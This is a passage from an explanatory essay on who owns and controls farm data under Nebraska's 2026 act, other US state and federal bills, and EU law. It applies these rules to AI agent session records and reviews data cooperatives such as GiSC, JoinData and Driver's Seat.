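In April 2026 Nebraska became the first US state to make farmers the legal owners of their farm data. The voluntary codes had left ownership to contracts that companies wrote, but the new law voids any contract term that waives a farmer's rights under it. Legislators have introduced similar bills in three other states and in Congress. The European Union instead gives users of connected machines a right to obtain and share their data, without deciding who owns it. Although Nebraska farmers own their data, they can't stop a company from training a model on it.

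### What a Nebraska farmer now owns

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) contains the Agricultural Data Privacy Act, which covers agronomic, climate and weather, land, livestock, management and sustainability data. Management data includes a farm's finances, its taxes and the prices it pays and receives. The act covers data only if it comes from Nebraska and someone could reasonably link it to a particular producer. A producer is anyone who owns, leases or rents the farm, land, animals or equipment behind the data. On a rented field, the landlord and the tenant both seem to fit that definition. The act doesn't rank their claims, though a tenant may want to keep yield records from the landlord.

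Under section 4, the producer owns the data and has "control" of it, meaning the powers to take substantially all the benefits of the data, to prevent others from doing so, and to transfer either of these powers to someone else. This definition closely resembles the test for control of digital assets such as cryptocurrency in the Uniform Commercial Code, the model business law that US states adopt. That test suits a token that only one person can spend, but the company also holds the farmer's yield records. The act therefore gives the company a "nonexclusive right of control", solely for providing services, maintaining equipment and doing any processing the farmer has authorised.

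How much this leaves the farmer depends on the definitions:

- *Aggregated data*, which nobody can reasonably link to one farm, doesn't count as agricultural data, so the farmer doesn't own it.
- *Derived data* is excluded too. It covers agronomic insights, reports, predictive models and anything else that a company has significantly modified or analysed.
- A *service* is anything a company provides to a producer that may be used to maintain, repair, secure or improve a product. The listed examples include "product improvement" and "internal algorithm training".

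A company can therefore train an algorithm on a farmer's records as part of providing a service, and the farmer owns no part of the resulting model. Ag Data Transparent's model contract divides the data in much the same way, but a farmer could in principle refuse to sign it.

A farmer's lawyer could argue for a narrower reading, but the company would probably still win. The definition concerns services provided to the producer, and training a model to sell to other farms is hardly a service to the farm that supplied the records. However, the drafters listed algorithm training by name, next to routine items such as recalls and software updates.

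A company that wants to sell a farmer's data needs the farmer's express written consent, which it must obtain through a clear and conspicuous disclosure separate from its main terms. This is an improvement on the certified farm products whose customers were treated as consenting to sharing when they accepted the terms. But the definition of a sale has ten exceptions, including transfers to an affiliate, to a contractor that processes the data, to a firm that buys the company, and to anyone else if the transfer provides a service to the farmer.

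Even when a farmer owns a record, the act gives them no right to see or copy it, have it deleted or find out what the company does with it.

### Enforcement and the first effects

Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, by asking a court for an injunction or for a penalty of $1,000 per violation, paid to the state. If the problem is weak security or a missing contract clause, the Attorney General must first notify the company, which avoids the penalty if it fixes the problem within 45 days and promises in writing not to repeat it. This grace period does not apply to unlawful sales.

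The act doesn't say what counts as a separate violation. If a company sold the records of 5,000 farms in one deal, the penalty would be $5 million if each farm counts as a violation, but only $1,000, too little to worry a big manufacturer, if the deal counts as one.

A Nebraska act requires every new contract that involves collecting or processing farm data in the state from 1 January 2027 to say that the company can't sell the data without the farmer's express written consent. The act voids only provisions that waive or limit its requirements, so a company that left out this clause would breach the act, but the contract would remain valid. The National Agricultural Law Center, which publishes legal research for farmers, instead reads the act as voiding any contract without the clause. Contracts made before the act took effect are exempt, so a farmer who signed up in 2024 may remain on the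 old terms for years.

Farmers can't sue under the act, but the clause could let them sue for breach of contract if a company sells data after promising not to. The company would argue that the act makes the Attorney General's powers the exclusive remedy.

Most of Nebraska's act took effect on 17 July 2026, according to *Nebraska Enacts First of Its Kind Agricultural Data Privacy Act* (2026), a guide by Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, a law firm that advises companies on compliance. Nofence, a Norwegian company that makes GPS livestock collars that let farmers move pasture boundaries by phone, has given the clearest response so far. AgriNews reported in December that Nofence now applies a policy that meets Nebraska's standard to customers in all 50 states, and that its US managing director said the company does not sell data.

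But Nofence says it had always treated customers as the owners of their data, so the law required little change. The act still allows it to use the data in aggregate and to improve its products. A company that sells identifiable farm records would be a better test of the law.

### The stronger bill that Nebraska dropped

State senator Mike Jacobson introduced the bill in January 2025 at the request of Governor Jim Pillen. The Nebraska Farm Bureau, the state's main farm organisation, pushed for it as a priority raised by its members. The original version, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2025), did not mention ownership in its list of rights, but it would have given farmers far more control.

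Under that version, a company would have needed authorisation to sell, provide or use a person's agricultural data. Farmers could have withdrawn their consent by written notice, and the company would then have had 30 days to delete the data. A company couldn't have offered a different service, benefit or reward to someone who refused consent. The Attorney General would have run an online page for complaints. The bill has "[XXXX]" in place of the penalty amount.

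Taken literally, the 2025 bill's ban on treating people differently would have required a company to provide yield maps to farmers who wouldn't let it collect yields. The ban needed an exception for data that a service can't run without, but the legislature removed the whole ban, along with the rights to withdraw consent and to have data deleted.

ArentFox Schiff's *Nebraska Signs First-in-the-Nation Agricultural Data Privacy Act Into Law* (2026) describes the change as a move from a consumer-privacy model to a property model, in which farmers' rights come from ownership instead of permission. The revised bill passed 49 to 0. The ownership provision restricted companies much less than the rules it replaced, since they kept the right to use the data for almost anything except sale.

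Some supporters described the new act as if it still contained the old bill's provisions. The Nebraska Farm Bureau told members in *Agricultural Data Privacy Bill Passes Final Reading* (2026) that any company wanting to access or use their data must first get their written consent. The final text requires written consent only for selling the data. A farmer who relied on the announcement might sign up to a new platform believing it couldn't train on the farm's records without asking.

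### Bills that would reach the finished model

Iowa and Missouri considered bills that would have given farmers a claim on what companies build from farmers' data. Both bills define *transformed data* as data that a company has analysed or combined by proprietary methods to produce something that copyright could protect. Their examples include predictive models, as well as the reports and recommendations that Nebraska leaves to companies.

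The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2763* (2026) would have given a producer who supplies raw data "full ownership rights" in the transformed data, including the right to copyright, license and sell it. A company that used the raw data to create transformed data would also have owed the producer fair market value for that use. Terms of service and click-through agreements could not have waived these rights.

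If two or more farmers supply yields for one forecasting model, the bill seems to give each of them full ownership of the same thing. The bill also conflicts with federal law, under which the author of a work owns the copyright. A state can't simply make a farmer the author of a report that a company's employees wrote.

The Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 3409* deals with the first problem by giving each farmer an ownership share in proportion to "the contribution of their raw data". Each of the 10,000 equal contributors would own 0.01% of the model. The bill leaves open whether contribution means the amount of data or the improvement it caused. In the worked example of 100 million users, an equal share of the data's value was about ten times what the provider would lose if one user left, so a rule based on the amount of data would give each user far more than they could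 win by bargaining alone.

Missouri's bill would also have required a company to do the following:

- get express, informed consent before collecting, using or sharing data, including data from the previous five years
- disclose the data's estimated commercial value, if it could reasonably work this out
- supply a copy in a standard format, and delete the data on written request
- avoid making equipment or services conditional on collecting or sharing more data than the service needs

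In addition, no company could have collected data from farms covering more than 25% of a county's agricultural acreage. A farmer-owned cooperative would have been exempt if it used the data only for its members. The cap would have kept any one company from holding most of the records in an area, but also made each company's dataset less useful to the farms in it.

By default, both bills would have given ownership of crop data to the landowner, even when a tenant did the farming. The tenant would have needed a written agreement to own the data.

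Colorado's bill was similar, with a 3% tax on transactions in transformed data, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Agricultural Data Privacy Bills Spreading Across the Farm Belt*. An amendment described in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* would have made data companies *fiduciaries* of the farmers they serve, requiring them to act in those farmers' best interests. Lawyers and trustees have the same kind of duty, which could have limited how companies used the data without anyone having to settle who owned a model.

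None of these state bills became law. A Colorado House committee voted 8 to 5 to postpone its bill indefinitely on 16 March 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Vote Summary*, 2026). Iowa's bill passed the House on 27 April but did not advance in the Senate before the session ended a few days later (Opsahl and Draisey, *The 2026 legislative session is over*, 2026). The bill was mainly about farmers' right to repair their own machinery, so its failure doesn't show what senators thought about data. Missouri's House did not refer its bill to a committee until 15 May (LegiList, *HB 3409*, 2026), the last day of the session.

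Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska introduced a federal Agricultural Data Privacy Act on 23 September 2026. *Ricketts Introduces Legislation To Protect Farmers, Ranchers Information* (2026), from the Nebraska radio station KVSH, describes it as a way to make the state's law a national standard. But according to the bill's summary, it would go further than the state's law by requiring companies to get written consent to use a producer's data as well as to sell it. It would also guarantee producers continued access to their data. The requirement for consent to use data may have very little effect if the bill defines "service" the same way as Nebraska's act. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

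| Law or bill | What a company must do to train a model on a farmer's records | Farmer's claim on the model | Who can sue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska, 2025 version | Get written consent | None | Attorney General | Replaced before passage |
| Nebraska, 2026 act | Nothing, if training is part of a "service" | None | Attorney General | In force |
| Iowa | Pay fair market value | Full ownership | Attorney General and farmers | Failed in the Senate |
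| Missouri | Get express, informed consent | Share in proportion to contribution | Attorney General and farmers | Died in the House |
| Federal bill, as summarised | Get written consent for use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Introduced |

Bills in Iowa and Missouri proposed penalties of up to $50,000 per violation and damages of up to $10,000 that farmers could claim without proving a loss. In Iowa, these remedies applied only to the bill's provisions on selling and licensing transformed data. The bill also gave farmers a right to delete their raw data but set no penalty for violating that right.

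### Access without ownership in the European Union

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected products rights to access and use data but does not create ownership of it, according to a review by Berisha and colleagues. A connected product is one that collects data about its use or surroundings and can transmit it, such as a car, a lift or a combine harvester. The user is whoever owns, rents or leases the product.

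A farmer with a connected harvester can demand the data about the machine's use that is readily available to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must supply it free, in a common machine-readable format, at the same quality as its own copy, and in real time where relevant and technically feasible. The farmer can also tell the manufacturer to send the data to someone else, such as an independent mechanic or a rival advice service. The manufacturer may charge that recipient a reasonable fee, limited to its costs if the recipient is a small or medium-sized business. Connected products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to make their data accessible to the user by default.

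Manufacturers can use non-personal data from the machine only under a contract with the user. This protection is limited because the contract may be a standard form. But the act also makes certain unfair data terms unenforceable when one business imposes them on another, and it presumes that a term is unfair if it stops a business from using data it generated. This gives farmers some protection against the take-it-or-leave-it contracts that dominated the American market.

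Several exclusions protect manufacturers:

- Users can't demand derived data if producing it took further investment, for example in the company's own algorithms.
- The rights don't cover content, such as a film played on a connected television.
- A manufacturer can insist on safeguards for trade secrets, and in exceptional cases can refuse access if serious economic damage is highly likely.
- Neither the user nor the recipient may use the data to develop a competing connected product.
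- The largest online platforms, which the EU regulates as "gatekeepers", can't receive data through this route.
- Most small manufacturers are exempt from the sharing duties.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Data Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would let a manufacturer refuse to share trade secrets if there is a high risk that they would reach entities in countries with weaker protection. It would also move the EU's rules for data cooperatives into the act.

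European farmers thus gain a practical benefit that Nebraska's act doesn't provide, because a farmer who can move ten years of field records to another service can leave a company without losing them. That gives the farmer a better alternative to staying and gives competing services a reason to make an offer. Still, a right to access helps only people who use it, and Berisha and colleagues describe a persistent gap between farmers' legal rights and their practical control. They suggest replacing the goal of ownership with *data sovereignty*, by which they mean a lasting ability to set, monitor and revoke the conditions of use.

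In 2022, some American farmers began suing John Deere, alleging that it had monopolised repairs by reserving its full diagnostic software for its own dealers. Deere settled the resulting class action by agreeing to make repair tools available to farmers. The case didn't determine who may use the yield records. But the method is relevant to data, because competition law lets customers sue together over a company's control of a market and seek damages larger than any one farmer could plausibly threaten to win. Iowa's legislators addressed repair and data ownership in the same bill.

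### Whether individual ownership is the right goal

The main economic argument for giving data to consumers comes from Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. It rests on data being *nonrival*, the economists' word for something that many firms can use at once. In a simplified form of their model, a firm's output is

$$Y = D^{\eta} L$$

where $D$ is the amount of data the firm can use, $L$ is its labour and $\eta$ is a small positive number. Suppose ten firms have equal amounts of data and $\eta$ is 0.06. If they share everything, each has ten times as much data as before and produces about 15% more with the same workers. No firm has lost anything in the process except an advantage over the others.

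Firms that own their customers' data share too little of it, because a rival that buys the data may use it to replace them. They also use more of it than the customers would choose. Jones and Tonetti find that consumers who own the data sell it to many firms, but hold some back to the extent that they care about privacy. In the model's numerical examples, consumer ownership comes close to the best possible outcome. A ban on selling data protects privacy but gives up the gains from sharing.

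By this standard, Nebraska has enacted half of the policy. Its act makes it harder for companies to sell the data but doesn't give farmers the right to a copy they could sell. If companies respond by selling less and farmers can't sell instead, fewer firms will have the data, which is the outcome Jones and Tonetti warn about. Missouri's bill was much closer to their proposal because it combined ownership with a right to export the data and sell it through any intermediary.

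The model is less reassuring about what people would be paid, because it leaves out the problem that Bergemann and colleagues analysed. A farmer who owns a record can refuse to sell it, but refusing doesn't make the record scarce if a thousand neighbours have already sold theirs.

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen objects to data ownership itself in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She argues that companies mostly collect data to learn about groups, so one person's data affects others who share some feature with them. In her example, people share photographs of their tattoos with a company, and the police use the collection to identify supposed gang members. The police may then detain someone with a similar tattoo who never used the service. Giving the people who shared photographs stronger property rights wouldn't help that person, who has no photograph in the collection and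 no contract to renegotiate.

Viljoen calls the relation between a person and a data collector *vertical*, and the relation among the people whom the data connects *horizontal*. Property rights and individual consent deal only with the vertical relation. She proposes that the people affected by a use of data should decide on it through democratic institutions, which might permit some uses that individuals would refuse and prohibit others for which individuals would gladly sell their data. This would require a body with legitimate authority to represent those people, and her theory leaves open much of how to create one for a group such as the users of a coding agent.

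Her objection is strong against ownership as a complete solution but weaker against ownership or access as a tool for organising, because a group can hardly withhold or transfer records over which its members have no legal power. The Nebraska act gives farmers the power to transfer control of their data, and it names cooperatives among the recipients to whom they may direct it in writing. If enough farmers used these provisions together, a cooperative could negotiate over sales of their data, but not over training, because the act lets the company train on the data without asking.

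### The same rules applied to an agent's session record

If a legislature copied Nebraska's act and replaced farms with accounts on AI agents, the developer whose agent loosened the password check would own the prompts, the corrections and the terminal output, as long as someone could link them to that developer. The provider could still train on them, because "internal algorithm training" counts as a service. The finished model would be derived data, so the developer would have no claim on it.

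The act would also allow most of the other arrangements in the providers' terms. GitHub could share Copilot data with Microsoft, its affiliate. SpaceX could receive Cursor's session records along with the company, because a transfer in an acquisition isn't a sale. A provider could sell session records without consent if nobody could reasonably link them to a user, since the act covers only identifiable data. The act would mainly stop providers from selling identifiable records to an outside laboratory without separate written consent. Even that would change little for Copilot users, because GitHub already promises not to pass on their data in this way.

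The other texts would change much more:

- *Nebraska's 2025 bill* would require written consent before training. Google also couldn't withhold Gemini Spark from users who refused, unless the law made an exception for data the agent needs to work.
- *Missouri's bill* would require express consent and would probably also prevent Google from tying the agent to the training permission, since Spark can carry out a task without training a later model on it. Each user would own a tiny share of the model.
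- *Iowa's bill* would let the provider train without asking but oblige it to pay. Its definition of a data transaction includes subscriptions, so a provider that sold subscriptions to a model might owe every user whose sessions went into it, and each of them would have a claim to own the whole model.

An opt-in rule such as Missouri's would do more for most users than a share of ownership, because many of them keep the default. If only a tenth of users consented, the provider would lose about $206 million a year, by the worked example's estimate, without anyone organising a strike. It might then offer users something for their consent, such as a discount, and they would learn what their permission is worth. But the other 90% would no longer contribute to improvements that benefit everyone.

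If a legislature copied the EU's Data Act instead, users could get their session records in a usable format and have the provider send them to a competitor, which was the most effective threat in Vincent and Hecht's simulations. But if the legislature also copied the Act's ban on developing competing products, the competitor could use the records to serve that user but not to train a rival agent. The ban would remove most of the bargaining power that access might have given a group of users.

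The Data Act currently covers AI agents only in limited cases. It applies to virtual assistants when they interact with a connected product, so it may cover a farmer's spoken command to a tractor, but it doesn't cover a request for an agent to repair a login page. Its rules on switching between cloud services could also help business customers take their data out, though how far those rules apply to AI agents is uncertain.

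The second half of the same Nebraska bill, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, regulates chatbots from 1 July 2027. Operators must, for example, tell children that they are talking to a machine and adopt a protocol for users who mention suicide. The act excludes tools designed and marketed mainly for developers. Although the bill gives ranchers ownership of the data from a cow's collar, it has no rule about who owns a chatbot conversation or whether an operator may train on it, so it leaves both questions to the operator's terms.

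### What European users of AI services can already demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers *personal data*, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. This usually includes a prompt or correction stored under someone's account. The GDPR doesn't make people owners of this data, but it gives them two rights that Nebraska's act leaves out.

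The first is the *right to object*. A company needs a legal basis for processing personal data, and AI providers often rely on "legitimate interests" instead of consent to train models. To use this basis, a company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the person's own interests don't outweigh it. People can object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The large providers' opt-out switches are easier to use because users don't have to give a reason.

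European regulators have accepted that legitimate interests can justify AI training. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set out how to assess this and listed an unconditional opt-out among the measures that can help a company's interests outweigh those of the people whose data it uses. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne declined to stop Meta from training on adult users' public posts, partly because users could object. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI and that people have an unconditional right to object.

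This makes the opt-out default lawful in many cases, so it helps providers as well as users. A group that wanted an opt-in rule would have to get it from providers or legislators. But the GDPR does let users refuse without relying on a provider's goodwill. If 100,000 European users of a coding agent objected in the same week, the provider would need a compelling reason to keep training on any of their personal data.

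The GDPR also provides a *right to portability*. People can obtain a copy of the personal data they have provided to a company, in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format, and give it to another company. Where technically feasible, they can have the first company send it directly. The right applies when the company processes the data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. A user's prompts normally qualify because the AI provider needs them to perform its contract, even if it relies on legitimate interests when it trains on them.

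The words "have provided" limit which data the right covers. Regulators interpret them to include data that a service observes, such as a record of someone's activity, but not what the company infers from it. In the login example, the developer could take the prompts, the corrections and probably the log of approvals, but not the provider's estimate of how satisfied the developer was. The agent's own edits are harder to classify, because the developer requested them but didn't write them. Without those edits, a log of corrections would be of little use for training a competing agent.

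The GDPR's rights of access and portability are weaker for people who use an AI agent through an employer's account. Employees generally have to send requests to their employer, and they may have no right to portability because they have no contract of their own with the provider. Much of the content of a business session also isn't personal data. The GDPR protects source code or a price list, even if it is confidential and valuable, only where it contains information about a person.

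## Data cooperatives in farming and elsewhere

A farmer with a copy of ten years of yield records still has little to bargain with, because hardly any buyer wants the records of one farm. A data cooperative is an organisation, owned by its members, that pools their data, decides who may use it and deals with the companies that want it. Farmers were among the first to try this, since many already sold their milk or bought their feed through cooperatives. Some of these ventures have lasted for years, mostly by saving their users paperwork rather than by winning them better terms.

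### How a data cooperative works

Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes a plan by the political economist Divya Siddarth and her colleagues for cooperatives to act as fiduciaries, as accountants do. The cooperatives would negotiate with companies, limit who may see, store or buy the data, and return the benefits to members as money, services or access. Siddarth argues for collective control partly because most data has several authors. An email thread, for example, involves everyone copied into it, so no single person can sensibly own it.

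Payment isn't essential to the idea. In *Data Unions*, Freedman (2023) wants elected organisations to bargain over what platforms may do with data, but opposes a wage for data because payment could encourage people to hand over more.

A cooperative that does sell data goes through five steps, and any of them can fail:

1. People join, usually by accepting a set of rules and sometimes by paying a fee. The cooperative has to offer them something useful while its pool is still too small to interest a buyer.
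2. Members supply the data. They can send copies to the cooperative, which must then store and protect them, or they can leave the data where it is and let the cooperative manage the permissions. Delegating access in this way is cheaper, but it works only while the company that holds the data keeps the connection open.
3. Members decide which uses to allow, by voting directly or by electing a board. If few of them turn up or understand what a buyer is asking for, the staff or the largest members decide.
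4. Buyers pay. They want records in a consistent format and proof that the cooperative may sell them, and they won't pay much if they can get similar data elsewhere.
5. The cooperative shares the surplus. Farm cooperatives traditionally pay a *patronage dividend*, in proportion to the business each member did with them. With data it is hard to know what to count, because a thousand routine records may be worth less than one rare one. Often there is nothing to share.

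### The Texas farmers who started early

In 2010 Billy Tiller, a cotton and sorghum farmer in West Texas, and his friend Monty Edwards, a crop insurance agent, wanted to reduce the paperwork for farm programmes and insurance. They decided that farmers needed a trusted organisation to combine records from incompatible systems. The Grower Information Services Cooperative (GiSC) received its charter in late 2012. Tiller (2015), in *Statement of Billy Tiller*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that GiSC had 1,300 members in 37 states.

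The United States had about two million farms at the time, so GiSC had recruited fewer than one in a thousand. The founders and staff had spoken personally with over 10,000 growers. Tiller estimated that 99.9% of them thought the cooperative was a good idea, yet at most 13% had joined. He told the committee that most of the others seemed likely to join once the software was ready, though he had an interest in sounding hopeful.

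GiSC's software, AgXchange, attached each record to a map of the farm. The best map belonged to the federal Farm Service Agency, which had drawn the boundaries of every farm registered with it. A 2008 law gave farmers the right to request their own part of the map, but there was no simple way to get it. GiSC began working with the agency in 2012, and the agency was willing to help, but by October 2015 GiSC was receiving maps for only some members who had consented.

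The founders did most of the work as volunteers until 2015, when GiSC hired its first executive director. Tiller promised that members would receive patronage dividends from GiSC's profits, but did not say that any had been paid.

GiSC also agreed to combine its platform with that of the Agricultural Data Coalition, a non-profit whose 14 founding members included universities and farm groups, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Data coalition growers join to launch national ag data cooperative*. AgFunderNews' *How Will Grower-Owned Digital Ag Tools Change the Game?* describes another GiSC venture, with IBM and a private company called Main Street Data, which had spent eight years collecting yields from 350 combine harvesters and claimed to have the largest and best dataset of its kind. A firm can evidently build a valuable dataset from carefully chosen machines without persuading thousands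 of farmers to join.

GiSC gave its members more control than an ordinary company would. It told Ag Data Transparent, a certification scheme, that nobody could sell the cooperative unless a majority of members agreed. GiSC's current size is unclear.

### JoinData: a cooperative of cooperatives

JoinData avoided most of the recruiting problem by starting with organisations that Dutch farmers already used. The feed cooperative Agrifirm, the cattle-breeding cooperative CRV and the dairy cooperative FrieslandCampina set it up in 2017. It also took over the data hub of EDI-Circle, a partnership of accountants that had run the hub for 12 years, according to van der Boom's *LTO new participant*. Rabobank and the farmers' lobby LTO Nederland joined too.

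JoinData already had about 16,500 connected farms when it was still mainly a dairy service. Two large cooperatives for arable farmers joined in July 2019, according to Boerenbusiness' *Cosun and Avebe join data platform JoinData* (2019). But in February 2023, Development Gateway's *An Agricultural Data Cooperative for Farmers and Farmer Cooperatives* (2023) put the number of farmers at just over 16,000. JoinData seems to have gained most of its farmers at the start, through its founders, and to have added few since.

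JoinData passes records from one business to another without owning or storing them, and gives each farmer a web page that lists every permission and lets the farmer switch it on or off. *JoinData houdt data in boerenhanden* (Koopman, 2021) reports a JoinData survey of over 600 dairy farmers in which only one in three knew whom they had authorised to share their data, and only about 30% trusted others to handle it carefully. One farmer with 320 cows told Koopman that he had found a permission on the page that he didn't remember giving, and had switched it off.

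Sener Celik, JoinData's director, told Koopman that a product developer can do nothing with one farmer's data, and that making separate agreements with many farmers is expensive. Companies pay JoinData for transporting data rather than for the data itself, because one connection to its platform costs less than separate links to every supplier and customer.

The founding members covered the start-up costs, but JoinData was eventually supposed to cover its own, and its attempt to do so caused a dispute. *Outrage about new conditions for JoinData* (van der Horst, 2023) reported that from 2024 a software company would pay €20 a year for each farm it served, on top of the €50 that each farmer paid. Uniform-Agri, which makes herd-management software for several thousand dairy farmers, stopped buying data. Its director, Harm-Jan van der Beek, estimated that if accountants and feed companies also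 paid €20 per farm, the charges for a group of 2,000 farms would total €220,000 a year, for a service that had cost almost nothing.

That is €110 per farm, enough to run a modest organisation. If a cooperative has fixed costs of $F$ a year, and each member brings in a fee $f$ and payments from buyers $b$ but costs $c$ to recruit and serve, it breaks even when the number of members is

$$N = \frac{F}{f + b - c}$$

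Suppose that $F$ is €550,000 and that $c$ is zero, which is a generous assumption. At €110 a farm, the cooperative needs 5,000 farms to break even. If members instead pay no fee and buyers pay about €1 a year for each member's data, roughly as in the earlier worked example, it needs 550,000 members, and posting one letter to each of them would use up that year's income.

Farmers' complaints to van der Horst were more about control. Many felt they had no choice about sharing their data, because their buyers made it a condition of delivery, and now they had to pay to share it as well. Some had complained to the Dutch competition regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), which had not yet decided what to do. JoinData holds a general assembly three times a year, but the votes belong to representatives of large organisations such as Rabobank and the Dutch Dairy Association. A farmer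 can switch a permission off but has no direct vote on the fee.

JoinData also depends on companies that have little reason to join. Development Gateway found that most of JoinData's members buy from farmers or serve them, while the machine makers that collect much of the data are largely absent and may see no benefit in sharing it. Some did connect. The milking-robot maker Lely agreed to, but had to adapt its software first, according to Boerenbusiness' *Lely geeft boer meer grip op data*. If a manufacturer decides this isn't worth the effort, a farmer's permission to share the data has no effect. JoinData was still operating in October 2024, when *What is JoinData?*, a help page from the software company Agrovision, described its use in dairy and pig farming.

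### What investors' money buys

Farmers Business Network is an investor-owned company, not a cooperative. It began in the United States in 2014 and at first charged farmers $500 a year. Members uploaded their seed results and the prices they had paid, and received comparisons with other farms that they could use immediately to choose seed or challenge a dealer's quote. The company then sold seed, chemicals and loans to the same farmers, so it didn't have to rely on selling data.

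Venture capital, including money from Google's investment arm, funded this company's early years, while GiSC relied on volunteers. The company raised $300 million in one round in 2021 and has signed up tens of thousands of farms. Farmers who joined its network got a better service sooner, but they have no vote on what it does with their records, and its owners could sell the company without asking them.

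### The UK's Farm Data Exchange and its critics

The UK's proposed Farm Data Exchange would work much like JoinData but would not be a cooperative. The Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), a public body that farmers fund through a compulsory levy, is promoting it. British farmers increasingly have to report the same environmental data to processors, retailers and banks, each in a slightly different format. The exchange would collect existing records and let farmers decide who sees them.

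AHDB's *Farm Data Exchange (FDE)* describes a pilot with 17 beef and dairy farmers. The prototype collected cattle movement records from the national register and data from processors and feed suppliers, then passed them to commercial carbon calculators. Farmers could choose the data sources and recipients, see what the system had shared, and withdraw access at any time. In April 2026, AHDB (2026) called the system technically viable and said it was preparing a business plan and looking for funding.

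About half of the farmers in an AHDB survey of roughly 450 said they would be likely to use the exchange. GiSC's experience suggests that far fewer would sign up, although the exchange would be easier to join than GiSC and would save farmers work immediately. Farmers also wanted clearer controls over how others use the data, according to *Summary of EWG meeting 23 February 2026* (2026), the minutes of a UK government working group.

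The objections that followed in August were more about the farmers' customers than the software. Kay (2026), in *AHDB defends Farm Data Exchange against GFC comparisons*, reported fears that supply chains would come to require the data. The GFC, or Greener Farms Commitment, was an earlier plan to add environmental standards to the UK's main farm assurance scheme, and many farmers had fiercely opposed the plan. One critic in Country Life's *Green Farm Commitment makes farmers see red* predicted that a voluntary trial would "inevitably become the industry standard". He also objected that farmers would be giving away environmental benefits they could otherwise sell.

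AHDB replied that the exchange would remain voluntary and under farmers' control. It can keep that promise for its own software, but it can't stop a supermarket from buying only from farms that share their data. AHDB expects such demands to grow, and its *Why collect environmental data?* predicts that banks will ask for more data as they come under pressure to show progress on emissions. When a buyer insists on the data, a farmer acting alone gains little from being able to switch off access. Suppliers might be able to refuse as a group, but the exchange has no mechanism for that.

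### Gig drivers and patients

Ride-hailing companies control drivers' data even more tightly than tractor makers control farmers' data. Hays Witt, who co-founded Driver's Seat, said in Mozilla Foundation's *Gig workers find solidarity through data* that drivers can see data about when and where to work "when that data is in the platforms' best interest". Driver's Seat, a driver-owned cooperative that started in 2019, had an app that recorded drivers' hours and earnings and showed them how to earn more. The cooperative could collect these records without asking Uber for them, but it couldn't see how Uber set fares or assigned trips.

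The Driver's Seat cooperative gave drivers its app for free and sold aggregated data to cities, according to Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021). *Driver's Seat*, a profile by its funder DRK Foundation, also lists state governments as customers, and the uses it lists include planning and policy enforcement. Public bodies are receptive customers, but they are a small market and buy slowly.

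By March 2024 the Platform Co-op Directory described Driver's Seat as in a phase of "reflection and introspection" and wrote about its achievements largely in the past tense. The entry lists finding funding and competing for market share as challenges. It also lists ten members, who are probably the formal owners and not everyone who used the app. It says the cooperative had operated for eight years, which doesn't fit a start in 2019, so its numbers may be unreliable.

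The Drivers Cooperative, a ride-hailing service in New York owned by its drivers, shows how depending on someone else's software can hurt a cooperative. It promised drivers $30 an hour, but in 2021 it was using a dispatch program made for limousine companies, which recorded trips but not the time between them, according to Documented's *The Rise and Fall of NYC’s Driver-Owned Ride-Share*. The cooperative couldn't reliably tell how many hours anyone had worked, so it struggled to honour the guarantee. Axios reported that it had raised only about $300,000 by mid-2021, mostly as debt.

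*The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (Tortorici, 2026) is a study of the cooperative based on 16 interviews and six months of observation. The cooperative's efforts to grow eventually split the driver members from the platform they were supposed to own. The people who could build and finance the technology wanted different things from the people who drove.

MIDATA, a Swiss health-data cooperative founded in 2015, avoids disputes over money by not paying for data. People store copies of their medical and fitness data in an account and choose which research projects may use it. Each member has one vote, and an ethics committee reviews the projects. The cooperative believes payment would attract people for the wrong reasons, and it puts any surplus back into its work. This approach suits medical research, where many people are glad to help. It would be harder to persuade developers to accept it when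 their records improve a commercial product they already pay for.

### European rules for data cooperatives

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, defines data cooperatives as organisations whose members are individuals, one-person businesses or small and medium-sized companies. Their main aims must include helping members to exercise their rights over data and negotiating terms for them before they agree to its use. JoinData would probably not qualify, because its members include a bank and some of the largest Dutch agricultural businesses.

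The act treats these cooperatives as one kind of *data intermediation service*, a neutral go-between for people who have data and people who want it. Such a service has to:

- notify the national authority before it starts
- operate through a separate legal entity, and not use the data for its own purposes
- offer access on fair and non-discriminatory terms, including price
- avoid making its price depend on whether a customer buys its other services
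- protect the data, keep a log of its activity and report unauthorised access
- arrange for members to recover their data if it becomes insolvent
- act in the best interests of the individuals it serves

These duties give members good reason to trust an intermediary, but they prevent it from growing as Farmers Business Network did, by using members' records to build other products for them. A cooperative that combines its members' records and sells only the resulting statistics, as Driver's Seat did, probably falls outside the definition. According to ACM's *Data Governance Act*, services that supply only the tools for sharing and leave businesses to find each other also fall outside it.

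The EU's Data Governance Act doesn't let a majority consent on behalf of a minority. Under the GDPR, consent to the use of personal data belongs to each individual, so a vote can narrow what the cooperative offers to buyers but can't release the records of a member who objects. Members of a cooperative in the EU therefore need to decide collectively on terms and individually on whether to take part.

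The system started slowly. In the Netherlands, ACM began enforcing the act only on 19 November 2024, over a year after it took effect, and the first Dutch registration came later. When a Dutch foundation for data vaults applied in April 2026, ACM took twelve weeks to register it (ACM, 2026).

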